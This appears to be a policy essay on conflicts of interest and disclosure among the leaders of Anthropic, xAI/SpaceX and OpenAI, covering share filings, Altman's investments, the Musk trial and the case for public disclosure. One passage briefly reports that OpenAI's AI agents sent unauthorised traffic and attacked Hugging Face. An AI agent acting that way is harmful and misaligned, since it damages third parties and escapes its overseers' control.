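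Anthropic disclosed its seven founders' shareholdings in its amended filing of 2 November. In the list reproduced by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the holdings are almost equal, ranging from 241.4 million Class A shares for Daniela Amodei to 245.3 million for Dario Amodei, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, given in Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, his holding is worth about $20 billion.

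Each founder planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in the offering, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian article that relays reports by TechCrunch and Kommersant. Each would keep about 3.2 percent of the Class A shares, or about 22 percent as a group. Astera puts the founders' combined voting power at 51.1 percent, but this does not fit its other figures. Class A carries 49.9 percent of the general votes, so holding 22 percent of it would give the founders about 11 percent of those votes. With the Class F votes, they would have about 61 percent if they all voted the same way.

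The filing also contained the first official figures for executive pay. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.41 million. Each had a salary of $654,167 and share and option awards valued at about $13.3 million. Most of the rest was security costs or proceeds from a share buyback. The company later raised their salaries in two steps, reaching $1.38 million each in July 2026. In October, shortly before the filing, it agreed to pay them up to two years' salary if they lost their jobs in certain circumstances.

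These figures are a poor guide to the leaders' financial incentives, because companies value share awards when they grant them. Another Financial Express report gives the details of the awards. At the offer price, the shares and options that Dario Amodei received in 2025 would be worth about $220 million if they all vested, rather than $13.3 million. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, was paid $720,250, but when he joined in 2024 he received 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. At $83 a share, those options would be worth over $1.1 billion once they had all vested. The executives' shares and options are a better guide than their annual pay to what they stand to gain from a successful model release.

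The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports that the Amodeis and the other founders have promised to give 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to charity. This would leave Dario Amodei with about $4 billion at the offer price. Directors and executive officers of listed companies must report gifts of their company's shares as well as sales, so the public will be able to track at least part of this giving.

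### xAI as a private company

xAI gave outsiders much less to work with. Musk founded it in Nevada in March 2023, and early state records named him as its only director. After xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, Musk was its president, treasurer and chief executive, as well as a director. The company did not have to explain who else advised him or how it dealt with conflicts of interest.

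xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of Anthropic's legal form. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own public mission. xAI had not announced the change, and it took more than a year to become news. Nevada's records were public, but nobody notified the people whose interests xAI's directors no longer had to consider.

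Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, so its listing did not restore the public-benefit duty.

### SpaceX's board and Musk's control

xAI never had to file a prospectus of its own. The rules applied to SpaceX's directors and executive officers instead of the people who run the AI business from day to day. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, names three executive officers: Musk, the president Gwynne Shotwell and the chief financial officer Bret Johnsen. Only Musk's biography includes a role at xAI. A head of research or safety at xAI would have to appear only if SpaceX counted that person as an executive officer of the whole group. Google DeepMind's leaders can fall outside Alphabet's filings for the same reason.

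Six of SpaceX's eight directors are not managers of the company, and four of those six have worked with Musk elsewhere. Ira Ehrenpreis is a director of Musk's car company, Tesla, and Antonio Gracias and Steve Jurvetson used to be. Luke Nosek and Musk both co-founded the payments company PayPal. Nosek was also once a director of DeepMind, but none of the eight directors' biographies mentions work on AI safety.

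Another director, Donald Harrison, is a senior executive at Google, whose AI models compete with xAI's. SpaceX's board classed him as independent after considering Google's investment in SpaceX and its business with the company, according to WHBL. A separate concern is that he may learn xAI's plans as a SpaceX director while working for a competitor. Anyone can now ask how SpaceX handles this, but the company does not have to disclose when Harrison recuses himself.

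The filing shows that Musk is harder to remove than any other leader of a frontier developer. On 1 May 2026 he had 85.1 percent of the votes, mostly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Under the charter that took effect with the listing, Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, whereas Meta's board can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg. Musk holds 93.6 percent of the Class B shares, so he can lose his posts only if he votes himself out or gives up most of those shares.

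About a fifth of the votes at SpaceX come from shares that Musk can already vote but will fully own only if the company meets certain targets. Reuters, in The Straits Times, describes an award of such shares that depends on SpaceX reaching a market value of $7.5 trillion and putting a million people on Mars. Musk's ordinary pay from SpaceX in 2025 was $54,080, which is an even poorer guide to his incentives than Dario Amodei's salary is to Amodei's.

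SpaceX also disclosed Musk's 2018 settlement with the SEC over his Twitter posts about Tesla. A court approved the settlement on 16 October 2018, within the ten-year reporting period. Under the current rules, SpaceX could probably omit it from filings made after October 2028, when Musk may well still be in charge.

### Deals among Musk's companies

The largest insider deals in the filing involve Gracias, who has been a SpaceX director since 2010 and runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. An xAI subsidiary leases computing equipment from Valor under three agreements that require about $20.2 billion in total payments. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor had received $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026. Funds linked to Valor also held 7.3 percent of SpaceX's Class A shares, though Gracias claims only part of the financial interest in them. He therefore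 has an interest in both the company paying for the leases and the firm receiving the money.

The leases may be good value, since xAI needed computing equipment quickly and Valor could finance it. Readers can't judge the price from the filing, but it identifies the deal and the director, so shareholders can ask who negotiated it. The ten percent exception for passive investors did not apply because Gracias runs Valor.

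xAI bought goods and services worth $1 billion from Tesla between the start of 2024 and April 2026. This was less of a revelation, because Tesla is itself a listed company and had to report significant deals with Musk's other businesses. Valor is private, so investors had no equivalent source for the leases. SpaceX's own purchases from Tesla rose from $4 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025, a figure that Electrek (2026) had reported as $144 million from the first version of the filing.

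Electrek also found that the filing undercut some of Musk's public claims. He had promoted Terafab and Macrohard, two large joint projects between Tesla and SpaceX, but SpaceX described both in the filing as being at a very early stage, with no binding commitments. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so their lawyers have a reason to correct what a chief executive has said elsewhere.

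The filing also lists smaller deals. SpaceX paid $4 million in 2025 to a security company that Musk owns, and xAI paid $2 million in rent to another of his companies. An investor might use these details to see how freely money moves among Musk's businesses, but they are of little use to a citizen worried about AI.

SpaceX's filing gave an incomplete account of xAI's past insider deals because it included only those that continued after the merger. It could therefore leave out a deal between xAI and a director that began in 2023 and ended in 2025, even though SpaceX reported its own insider deals from January 2023 onwards. If xAI had listed separately, it would have had to report deals that had ended during the same period.

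Investors found other gaps, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. In a letter to SpaceX, they complained that the company had not discussed whether xAI's assets had lost value, and they pointed to staff departures from xAI and Musk's remark that it needed rebuilding.

### What neither company had to publish

The rules on careers, court records and pay cover directors and executive officers, and Anthropic's trustees are neither. Anthropic would have to report a substantial deal with the trust, because the trust holds the only Class T share and is therefore a large owner of a voting class. But no rule requires the trustees to list their own investments. Anthropic describes them as "financially disinterested" and designed the trust to keep them from having a financial interest in the company, but a trustee could still own shares in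 a rival, a chip maker or a cloud provider, and the public would have no way of knowing. This is a serious omission, because the trustees' independence is the main reason to give them power over the board.

Directors and executives also did not have to disclose stakes in firms that do no business with the company. SpaceX reported that Musk owned about 20 percent of Tesla because the two companies trade with each other. It named his brain-implant company, Neuralink, in his biography but did not have to state the size of his stake. Randy Glein, another SpaceX director, co-founded a venture capital firm that has invested in more than 100 companies. If one of them competes with xAI but does no business with SpaceX, his interest in it can remain private. The rules on personal debts are similarly narrow. The filing shows that Musk and Nosek had pledged some of their SpaceX shares as security for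 loans, but SpaceX did not have to disclose loans backed by other property.

Neither company had to report how its directors voted on safety decisions, or whether they voted at all. Anthropic named the two members of its safety committee but did not have to publish their advice or disclose when executives rejected it. A resignation over such a dispute could become public through the rules on departing directors, but if a director lost the argument and stayed on the board, there would be no public record of it.

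## What stayed undisclosed at OpenAI, and how did it come out?

OpenAI is still private, so it has not had to publish a list of insider deals like those in the Anthropic and SpaceX filings. Most of what outsiders know about its leaders' investments comes from unnamed sources in newspaper reports and from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who runs a competitor. Much of it surfaced in the spring of 2026, more than two years after some of OpenAI's directors worried that they knew too little.

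### The dismissal and the unpublished review

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman and removed both men from the board. They publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example. Brockman quit in protest (Fortune, 2023), and Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, later said he regretted his part. On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor.

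The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by Mint, that Altman's potential conflicts of interest contributed to his dismissal. He had used his position as head of the investment firm Y Combinator to build up stakes in hundreds of start-ups. Some of the directors who dismissed him felt that, without a list of these stakes, they could not work out how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI. Recusal was little help, because a board can't ask someone to step out of a decision over an interest it doesn't know about.

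The new board set up a committee of two directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, to oversee a review of the events. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Both men had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they were not neutral about his return. WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the previous board.

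In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. According to the summary on OpenAI's website, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. The directors had acted within their broad discretion, it found, but in a hurry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is narrower than finding that he had done nothing wrong. The board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

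WilmerHale ruled out several causes for the dismissal, including concerns about product safety, the company's finances and its statements to investors. The published summary doesn't mention Altman's personal investments, but in the same announcement the board said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. Readers can't tell from the summary whether the lawyers found a weakness in the old policy or the new board was making a routine improvement.

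### A policy the public could not read

OpenAI once reported that its conflict-of-interest policy was open to the public. Charities state on their annual Form 990 whether the public can see their governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy. In its return for 2021, OpenAI said that documents were available on request. It also said it enforced the policy by having the board's secretary remind directors and officers of it once a year and answer their questions.

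In January 2024 the magazine Wired reported that OpenAI had declined its request for the documents. OpenAI said its practice had changed and supplied only a limited financial statement. It was probably within its rights, since a charity can keep such a policy private. Two months later the board adopted the stronger policy but, according to the Journal, never disclosed the details. The board did say that an audit committee would review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. Outsiders still don't know whether he has to give that committee a full list of his holdings.

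OpenAI's tax returns disclosed no deals with insiders either. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, OpenAI answered no to the question of whether the charity did business with insiders or companies they control. Yet in 2024 OpenAI made agreements with the discussion site Reddit and the fusion company Helion Energy, and Altman had a large stake in both.

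The answer was probably still correct, because OpenAI did its business through commercial subsidiaries, and the form does not cover their deals. The charity itself had one employee that year and spent $7.8 million. OpenAI had given the same answers for 2023.

Journalists could trace part of Altman's wealth from other records. Fortune's *How much is OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman worth* (2024) used regulatory filings and Bloomberg's estimates to find $1.2 billion in venture funds such as Hydrazine Capital. But Bloomberg's calculation left out his stakes in private companies that did not disclose them. Those holdings are the most likely to matter when OpenAI chooses a supplier or partner.

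### The Helion proposal

The Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had recently asked OpenAI to invest about $500 million in Helion, which was running short of cash, and to lead its next funding round. Altman was one of Helion's largest investors and had put $375 million into it in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation.

A court exhibit later put Altman's stake in Helion at $1.7 billion at the end of 2025. If that figure was based on Helion's January 2025 valuation of $5.4 billion, he owned a little over 30 percent of the company. At a valuation of $35 billion, his stake would have been worth about $11 billion on paper. This is a rough estimate, because start-ups often issue several classes of shares with different values.

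OpenAI refused to invest in Helion. Employees who considered the request doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided an internal chat channel about it because they feared that a court might read their messages. But OpenAI did agree to a deal that gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion cited the contract to potential investors and then sought $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, still almost three times the previous one. Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, led the round. OpenAI could therefore raise the value of Altman's stake without buying shares, especially because Helion has no revenue and its price depends on what investors expect.

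The Journal also reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office (which manages his household's investments) held shares. In January, OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that Altman helped start. This case looks less troubling because his spokesperson said he owned no equity in the company.

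Much of this account rests on unnamed people who knew about the discussions. Later documents, including a letter from Congress, repeat the Helion story but cite the Journal, so they don't confirm it independently. But the trial that spring confirmed that Altman had a very large stake in Helion and that Helion had an agreement with OpenAI.

### What the trial revealed

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He later sued Altman, Brockman and the company, claiming they had abandoned its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before the trial. This process, called discovery, gave Musk's lawyers access to financial details that no regulator had required OpenAI to publish.

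On 12 May 2026, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held or had held a stake. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the main figures, as market values at the end of 2025.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion | Agreement in 2024 to secure future energy; talks on a larger deal in 2026 |
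| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | A deal that Reuters does not describe |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | A deal that Reuters does not describe |
| Cerebras | Computer chips | $3.2 million | Computing deal worth $10 billion |
| Reddit | Discussion site | None left; worth over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | Content partnership agreed in May 2024 |

The other four were Degree, a staff-management software company; Humane, an AI device maker; Software Applications, an AI software company; and Trialspark, a drug developer now called Formation Bio.

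Helion accounts for most of the total of more than $2 billion that made headlines. Forbes estimated Altman's fortune at $4 billion, so his Helion stake may be over two-fifths of it. The Cerebras contract is enormous, but his stake in that company is less than a thousandth of his fortune and seems unlikely to have swayed him. A stock-market listing would not necessarily reveal every such stake, because US securities rules have a ten percent exception.

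Altman's outside holdings matter more because he owns no OpenAI shares directly. In court he confirmed only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His salary was $66,000 in 2024, and he told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. Owning no shares does give him less reason to rush out a product for the money. But unlike OpenAI, boards of public companies usually pay the chief executive largely in shares and restrict large outside investments, so that the executive gets rich only if the company does well.

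Brockman, by contrast, testified on 4 May that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company, as AP reported in WTOP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, his stake is about 3.5 percent. Anthropic and SpaceX had to publish similar figures for their leaders when they listed. The public learned Brockman's figure because a rival's lawyers could question him under oath.

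The trial also showed that Brockman had stakes in two start-ups that Altman had backed, and a share of Altman's family fund. If that fund owns part of a company that wants to do business with OpenAI, Altman's recusal would not remove the conflict of interest, because Brockman could also profit from the deal. Accounts of Brockman's testimony do not make clear which companies the fund owned stakes in or whether he decided on any deals with them.

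### Altman's answer, and the limits of recusal

Altman denied Musk's claims. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks with Reddit. Altman replied that others had been in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this a standard recusal that the company had discussed thoroughly.

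OpenAI's directors have stood by him. The Journal reported that some shareholders were privately asking whether he should lead the company through a listing, and had suggested Taylor as a replacement. Taylor responded by calling him "uniquely qualified" for the job. The directors' support is evidence in his favour because they can see internal records that outsiders can't, but they also have a stake in defending their choice of chief executive.

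Recusal lets the other directors judge a deal on its merits, provided they know about the recused director's private interest and have none of their own. OpenAI declined to invest in Helion even though Altman wanted the deal and stood to gain billions from it on paper, which is the best evidence that the company's safeguards can work.

Recusal has much less effect on how a proposal reaches the board. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked the board to explore working with Helion and told the directors it was a good deal. Even if he then left the room, the directors had already heard his opinion. The employees who study such a proposal also know that the person who may decide their next promotion wants it to succeed.

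Altman says he took part in the talks with Reddit and left approval of the final terms to the board. A board can reject bad terms, but it may never learn about better ones that someone else could have negotiated. The partnership may well have been good for OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the terms and the alternatives that the negotiators considered.

Some conflicts never come before OpenAI's board. According to the Journal, Altman asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank did invest, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally. A company that wants good relations with OpenAI has an obvious reason to please its chief executive, though Son may simply have liked Helion. The Helion investment required no decision at OpenAI, so Altman had nothing to recuse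 himself from.

Recusal can also fail because the people who remain have interests of their own. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company on its promises to California, says that Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, as Altman does. It puts the Cerebras contract at $20 billion, twice Reuters' figure. If the campaigners are right about the shares, all three men would have had to recuse themselves to keep private interests out of the decision.

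When a chief executive often recuses himself, the company loses his judgment on those decisions. Energy and computing power are among an AI developer's largest costs, and Altman has invested in suppliers of both. In March 2026 he left Helion's board because OpenAI and Helion were exploring a large-scale partnership and he found it difficult to serve on both boards. He remained one of Helion's largest shareholders.

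### The verdict and the inquiries

Musk lost on 18 May. After about two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine unanimously found that he had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

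Musk had asked for $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal as an officer and director. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. It also made no finding on whether Altman had acted wrongly over his investments or whether his recusals had been adequate. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An appeal would first have to address the time limit, so it might never reach Altman's investments.

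On 8 May, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about investments by nonprofits in start-ups and other companies. He said the committee was examining whether such investments artificially inflate the value of companies in which a nonprofit's leaders have a stake. He asked for a briefing, all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and documents about the audit committee by 22 May.

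Comer relied heavily on press reports and in one place went beyond them. He wrote that the board had asked Altman to step down in 2023 because it knew so little about his investments. The Journal had described his possible conflicts only as a contributing factor. Comer's request for the policies was still a good one, because they would show what Altman had to tell the board and who checked it. But the committee would not have to publish the policies if it received them.

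On 12 May, the day Molo showed the court the list of holdings, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to look closely at OpenAI's documents before a stock-market listing. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions". They worried that state pension funds and ordinary savers could automatically acquire OpenAI shares through index funds, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. The SEC declined to comment.

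Neither letter is a finding of wrongdoing. In October, *OpenAI Report Card* mentioned both the House investigation and the attorneys general's letter but reported no result from either, although its authors would have had good reason to publicise one. The SEC may examine the deals more closely anyway. OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a listing by 9 June (AP, 2026), and SEC staff normally review a company's disclosures about insider deals before the company can sell shares to the public.

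Two other inquiries concern OpenAI's own conduct. According to the same campaign site, California's attorney general is investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The site also reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents about safety and privacy from OpenAI and Anthropic.

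### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

The officials with the most direct authority over OpenAI's governance are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which under OpenAI's mission means all of humanity.

OpenAI originally proposed ending the nonprofit's control over its commercial business. Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed it to drop that idea, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a binding agreement that either side can enforce in a San Francisco court. It gives the OpenAI Foundation the sole power to appoint directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and the power to remove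 them, but it doesn't describe the removal power as "sole". This is consistent with how the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain reads the Foundation's powers.

The two boards can share most of their members. This lets the Foundation's directors see for themselves what the company is doing instead of relying on its managers to tell them. But the two organisations' interests can conflict, for example over how much free access the Foundation should get to OpenAI's technology and staff. The agreement gives the Foundation's board the final decision in that dispute. If most of its members also sit on the company's board, though, they represent both sides.

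The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. The committee that can halt a model's release belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may not join the company's board. Both states also required the Foundation to have at least one more separate director within a year. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

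*OpenAI Report Card* gave OpenAI credit for meeting the minimum on board independence "but not the intent", and suggested that Christiano's appointment was a public-relations move. The site is campaign material, and it describes Altman's deals as "self-dealing", which no court has found. The site is right that two separate directors cannot outvote the nine who sit on both boards. But Kolter has access that critics lack, because the agreement entitles him to observe the company's board meetings and receive the information its directors regularly get. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), also written by campaigners, calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but accepts that the Foundation kept its critical responsibility for safety.

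OpenAI promised to tell California far more than it promised to tell the public. The table sets out the main terms of that agreement.

| Subject | What California receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the mission | The chance to meet senior company managers every quarter and Foundation directors twice a year | A report at least once a year |
| A change of control or mission, weaker Foundation rights or a headquarters outside California | At least 21 days' written notice, with the important facts | No promised notice |
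| The safety committee's powers | Notice before important changes, and a copy of the contract that secures its powers over the company | No promised notice or copy |
| Conflicts of interest | A commitment to have "robust" policies, with no duty to file them | No promised publication |
| Directors' and executives' investments | No specified filing | No promised publication |

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that Jennings must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. Confidential notice lets a state question a plan while there is still time to change it, and lets OpenAI be frank without revealing its plans to competitors. But the public has to trust that officials ask the right questions, and neither state promised to publish the answers.

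The California agreement covers conflicts of interest less fully than changes in corporate structure. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit committee, but the company's own board decides who counts as independent. Taylor's independence could be difficult to judge because the campaign site lists Sierra, the AI company he runs, as an official partner of OpenAI. Directors who sit on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

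Bonta's office promised not to object, provided that OpenAI had disclosed every fact material to the review. If OpenAI left one out, the state could argue that the promise no longer holds. The agreement does not show whether the office had seen a list of Altman's holdings like the one Molo produced in court six months later.

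## Why would the public, and not only investors, have a claim to this information?

US disclosure law puts investors first, and the legal scholar Ann Lipton has argued for changing this. Lipton (2018) credits securities disclosure with deterring fraud, helping markets set fair prices and stopping insiders from trading on what only they know. Lipton (2019) points out in *Not Everything is About Investors* that regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have also long used these filings. Reformers called for general disclosure duties in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century and again in the 1970s. Both times the proposals became rules for disclosure to investors, who were expected to act as a proxy for society. Lipton thinks this compromise has failed because large investors use what they learn to steer managers in their own favour, and huge companies can now stay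 private and publish very little.

Five arguments for a public claim apply to the leaders of AI developers in particular, and they justify different amounts of disclosure.

### People at risk have no shares to sell

An investor who distrusts a company's leaders can sell the shares. Someone whose job or safety depends on an AI developer's decisions may have no shares to sell, and avoiding the company's products would not help much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that people can greatly reduce their own risk from cars and tobacco by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once it is widely used. If people who bear a risk are entitled to know who makes the decisions and what might influence those people, the public has a claim to know this about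 AI developers' leaders.

Lipton (2022) argues in *Corporate Reporting* that the US system expects companies to pursue profit and relies on others to make bad behaviour expensive. Regulators fine companies that break the law, customers buy elsewhere and employees leave for better employers. None of them can do this without information, so she would require every large company, measured by assets, employees and revenue, to report publicly on matters such as corporate governance, political activity and working conditions.

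Employees probably have the most leverage at an AI developer, because few people can do the work. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a study of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, reports that by November 2023 OpenAI was offering top researchers from rival firms up to $10 million. That month, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman and resigned. This is the kind of pressure Lipton has in mind, but the employees applied it when the board had given no public example of the dishonesty it alleged. They might have made the same threat if they had known more about Altman's outside interests, but they would have been better placed to decide.

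A sceptic can accept that the public bears the risk and still want disclosure rules to cover models and incidents rather than people. Whether directors are honest or have conflicts of interest doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, and test results and incident reports are more direct evidence. Bommasani and colleagues make proposals that fit this view. They want developers to be more open about how they obtain data, manage safety, protect their models and test them before release, and they want better information about the models' effects afterwards. They do not ask for information about leaders' finances or careers.

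This is a good reply to anyone who wants to know everything about the people in charge. It is less convincing for the decisions that safety rules leave to a developer, such as which tests to run, whether a strange result is minor and whether a release can wait. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 from AI agents that would later attack Hugging Face, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An incident report can describe such a misjudgement only after it has happened.

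Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to name in advance the people who can stop a system's training or use, and to record who is responsible for the decision to proceed. They approve of the rule, now common in companies' published principles, that a model must never resist being shut down, but they note that it leaves open who decides to shut the model down.

Developers would publish only a summary of each important decision, including who was responsible for it, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. A supervisor would read the full record, including the challengers' names, which would not be published so that junior staff could object safely. People at risk would then know who was responsible without learning much about anyone's private affairs. The summary would also need to include any relevant interests, because otherwise the public would not learn whether the person responsible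 had a financial reason to approve the decision.

### Companies ask for trust because of who governs them

Anthropic cites its financially disinterested trustees as a reason to trust it, and OpenAI cites the charity that controls it. A company that asks for trust because the people governing it are independent is making a factual claim. If people should not have to rely on claims they cannot check, the company should publish enough for outsiders to check this one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach to developers' safety claims, and the same reasoning applies to claims about who is in charge.

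Anthropic once said of its trust that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works". Outsiders who want to see this too need more than a list of the trustees' powers. Fan and Nguyen expect much of the trust's influence to be informal, because directors who know that the trustees can replace them may adjust their decisions in advance. A stock-market filing would not reveal this influence, but a public record of the trustees' main decisions might give some clues.

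Even the membership of a board can be hard to check. Fan and Nguyen tried to reconstruct OpenAI's from tax returns, announcements and directors' LinkedIn profiles. In its return for 2017, OpenAI reported eight board members, but Fan and Nguyen found only six names. For 2021 it reported eight and named ten, perhaps because some had left during the year. In March 2019 a blog post named Shivon Zilis as a director, while OpenAI's new homepage, published the same day, listed Sue Yoon instead. These look like clerical slips rather than concealment, but they meant that outsiders could not always tell who was on the nonprofit board OpenAI was asking people to trust.

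Courts, investors and the press can check such claims, and at OpenAI they brought Altman's investments to light, but only through leaks and a lawsuit by a wealthy competitor. The jury in that lawsuit never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Investors can demand information before they put money in, but they don't have to share it and may not want what the public wants. For example, an investor might be pleased to learn that a chief executive stood to gain from faster releases.

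A more serious problem is that the argument applies only to companies that ask for this kind of trust. xAI quietly gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation while it was private. By this reasoning, it owed the public less information than before. A disclosure rule based only on this argument would reward companies for promising less.

### Should AI leaders disclose as much as public officials?

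Fan and Nguyen expect the winners of the AI race to have "a very dominant role in society", because every sector of the economy will run on their models. If people with that much power over others should reveal their financial interests, as senior officials must, then the leaders of AI developers should too. Fan and Nguyen do not draw this conclusion.

Treating the leaders of AI developers like public officials would require much fuller disclosure than securities law does. Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, the US president, members of Congress, federal judges and senior officials file public reports on their assets, income, debts and outside positions, and on most assets of their spouses and dependent children. They list almost any investment worth more than $1,000, whether or not it relates to their work, and give its value in broad bands.

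A listed company's filings could leave out the 4 percent stake in a chip supplier held by Ms Holt, the fictional director. On such a form, she would have to name the supplier and put the stake in the top band, over $50 million. Readers would learn that the stake was very large, but not that it was worth $800 million.

The obvious objection is that AI leaders hold no public office. Unlike AI executives, officials can tax people, imprison them or send them to war, and they do so on the public's behalf. Officials' financial disclosures also help enforce a federal law that generally forbids executive-branch officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. The state can regulate AI companies from outside, as it regulates drug makers and oil companies, whose chief executives do not publish their households' investments.

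This objection depends on strong outside regulation. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that, for most AI developers, outsiders can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine. Where an AI developer needs no such approval, its chief executive makes a decision that an official would make in another industry, which makes the comparison with officials more persuasive. If a government agency gained the power to block releases, there would be less reason to disclose the chief executive's household finances and more reason to disclose those of the agency's staff.

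In 2025, Elon Musk ran xAI while also serving as a "special government employee", a temporary federal official. Fan and Nguyen worried that he could use his access to sensitive government data to train xAI's models. Special government employees often file their financial reports confidentially, so treating AI leaders like officials would not necessarily make their finances public. The rules for officials are more useful as a model for a disclosure form, especially their broad value bands, than as proof that executives should have to file one.

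### Conflicts of interest without bad faith

Safety decisions often depend on judgement because the evidence is incomplete. A private interest can influence an honest person's judgement without that person noticing. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a decision whether this happened, so they need to know about the interest itself.

Fan and Nguyen provide much of the support for this argument. They argue that the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not protect these companies from the ordinary conflicts that any board faces. Musk, for example, diverted thousands of Nvidia chips from Tesla to X and xAI. He was also on both sides of xAI's March 2025 purchase of X, which valued X at $33 billion. Fan and Nguyen could not tell whether independent parties would have agreed to the terms.

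These examples concern money and chips rather than safety, and neither they nor Altman's investments show that a private interest led a developer to release a model too early. The argument relies on what is known about conflicts of interest in general, which is a reasonable basis for a modest rule but not for a drastic one.

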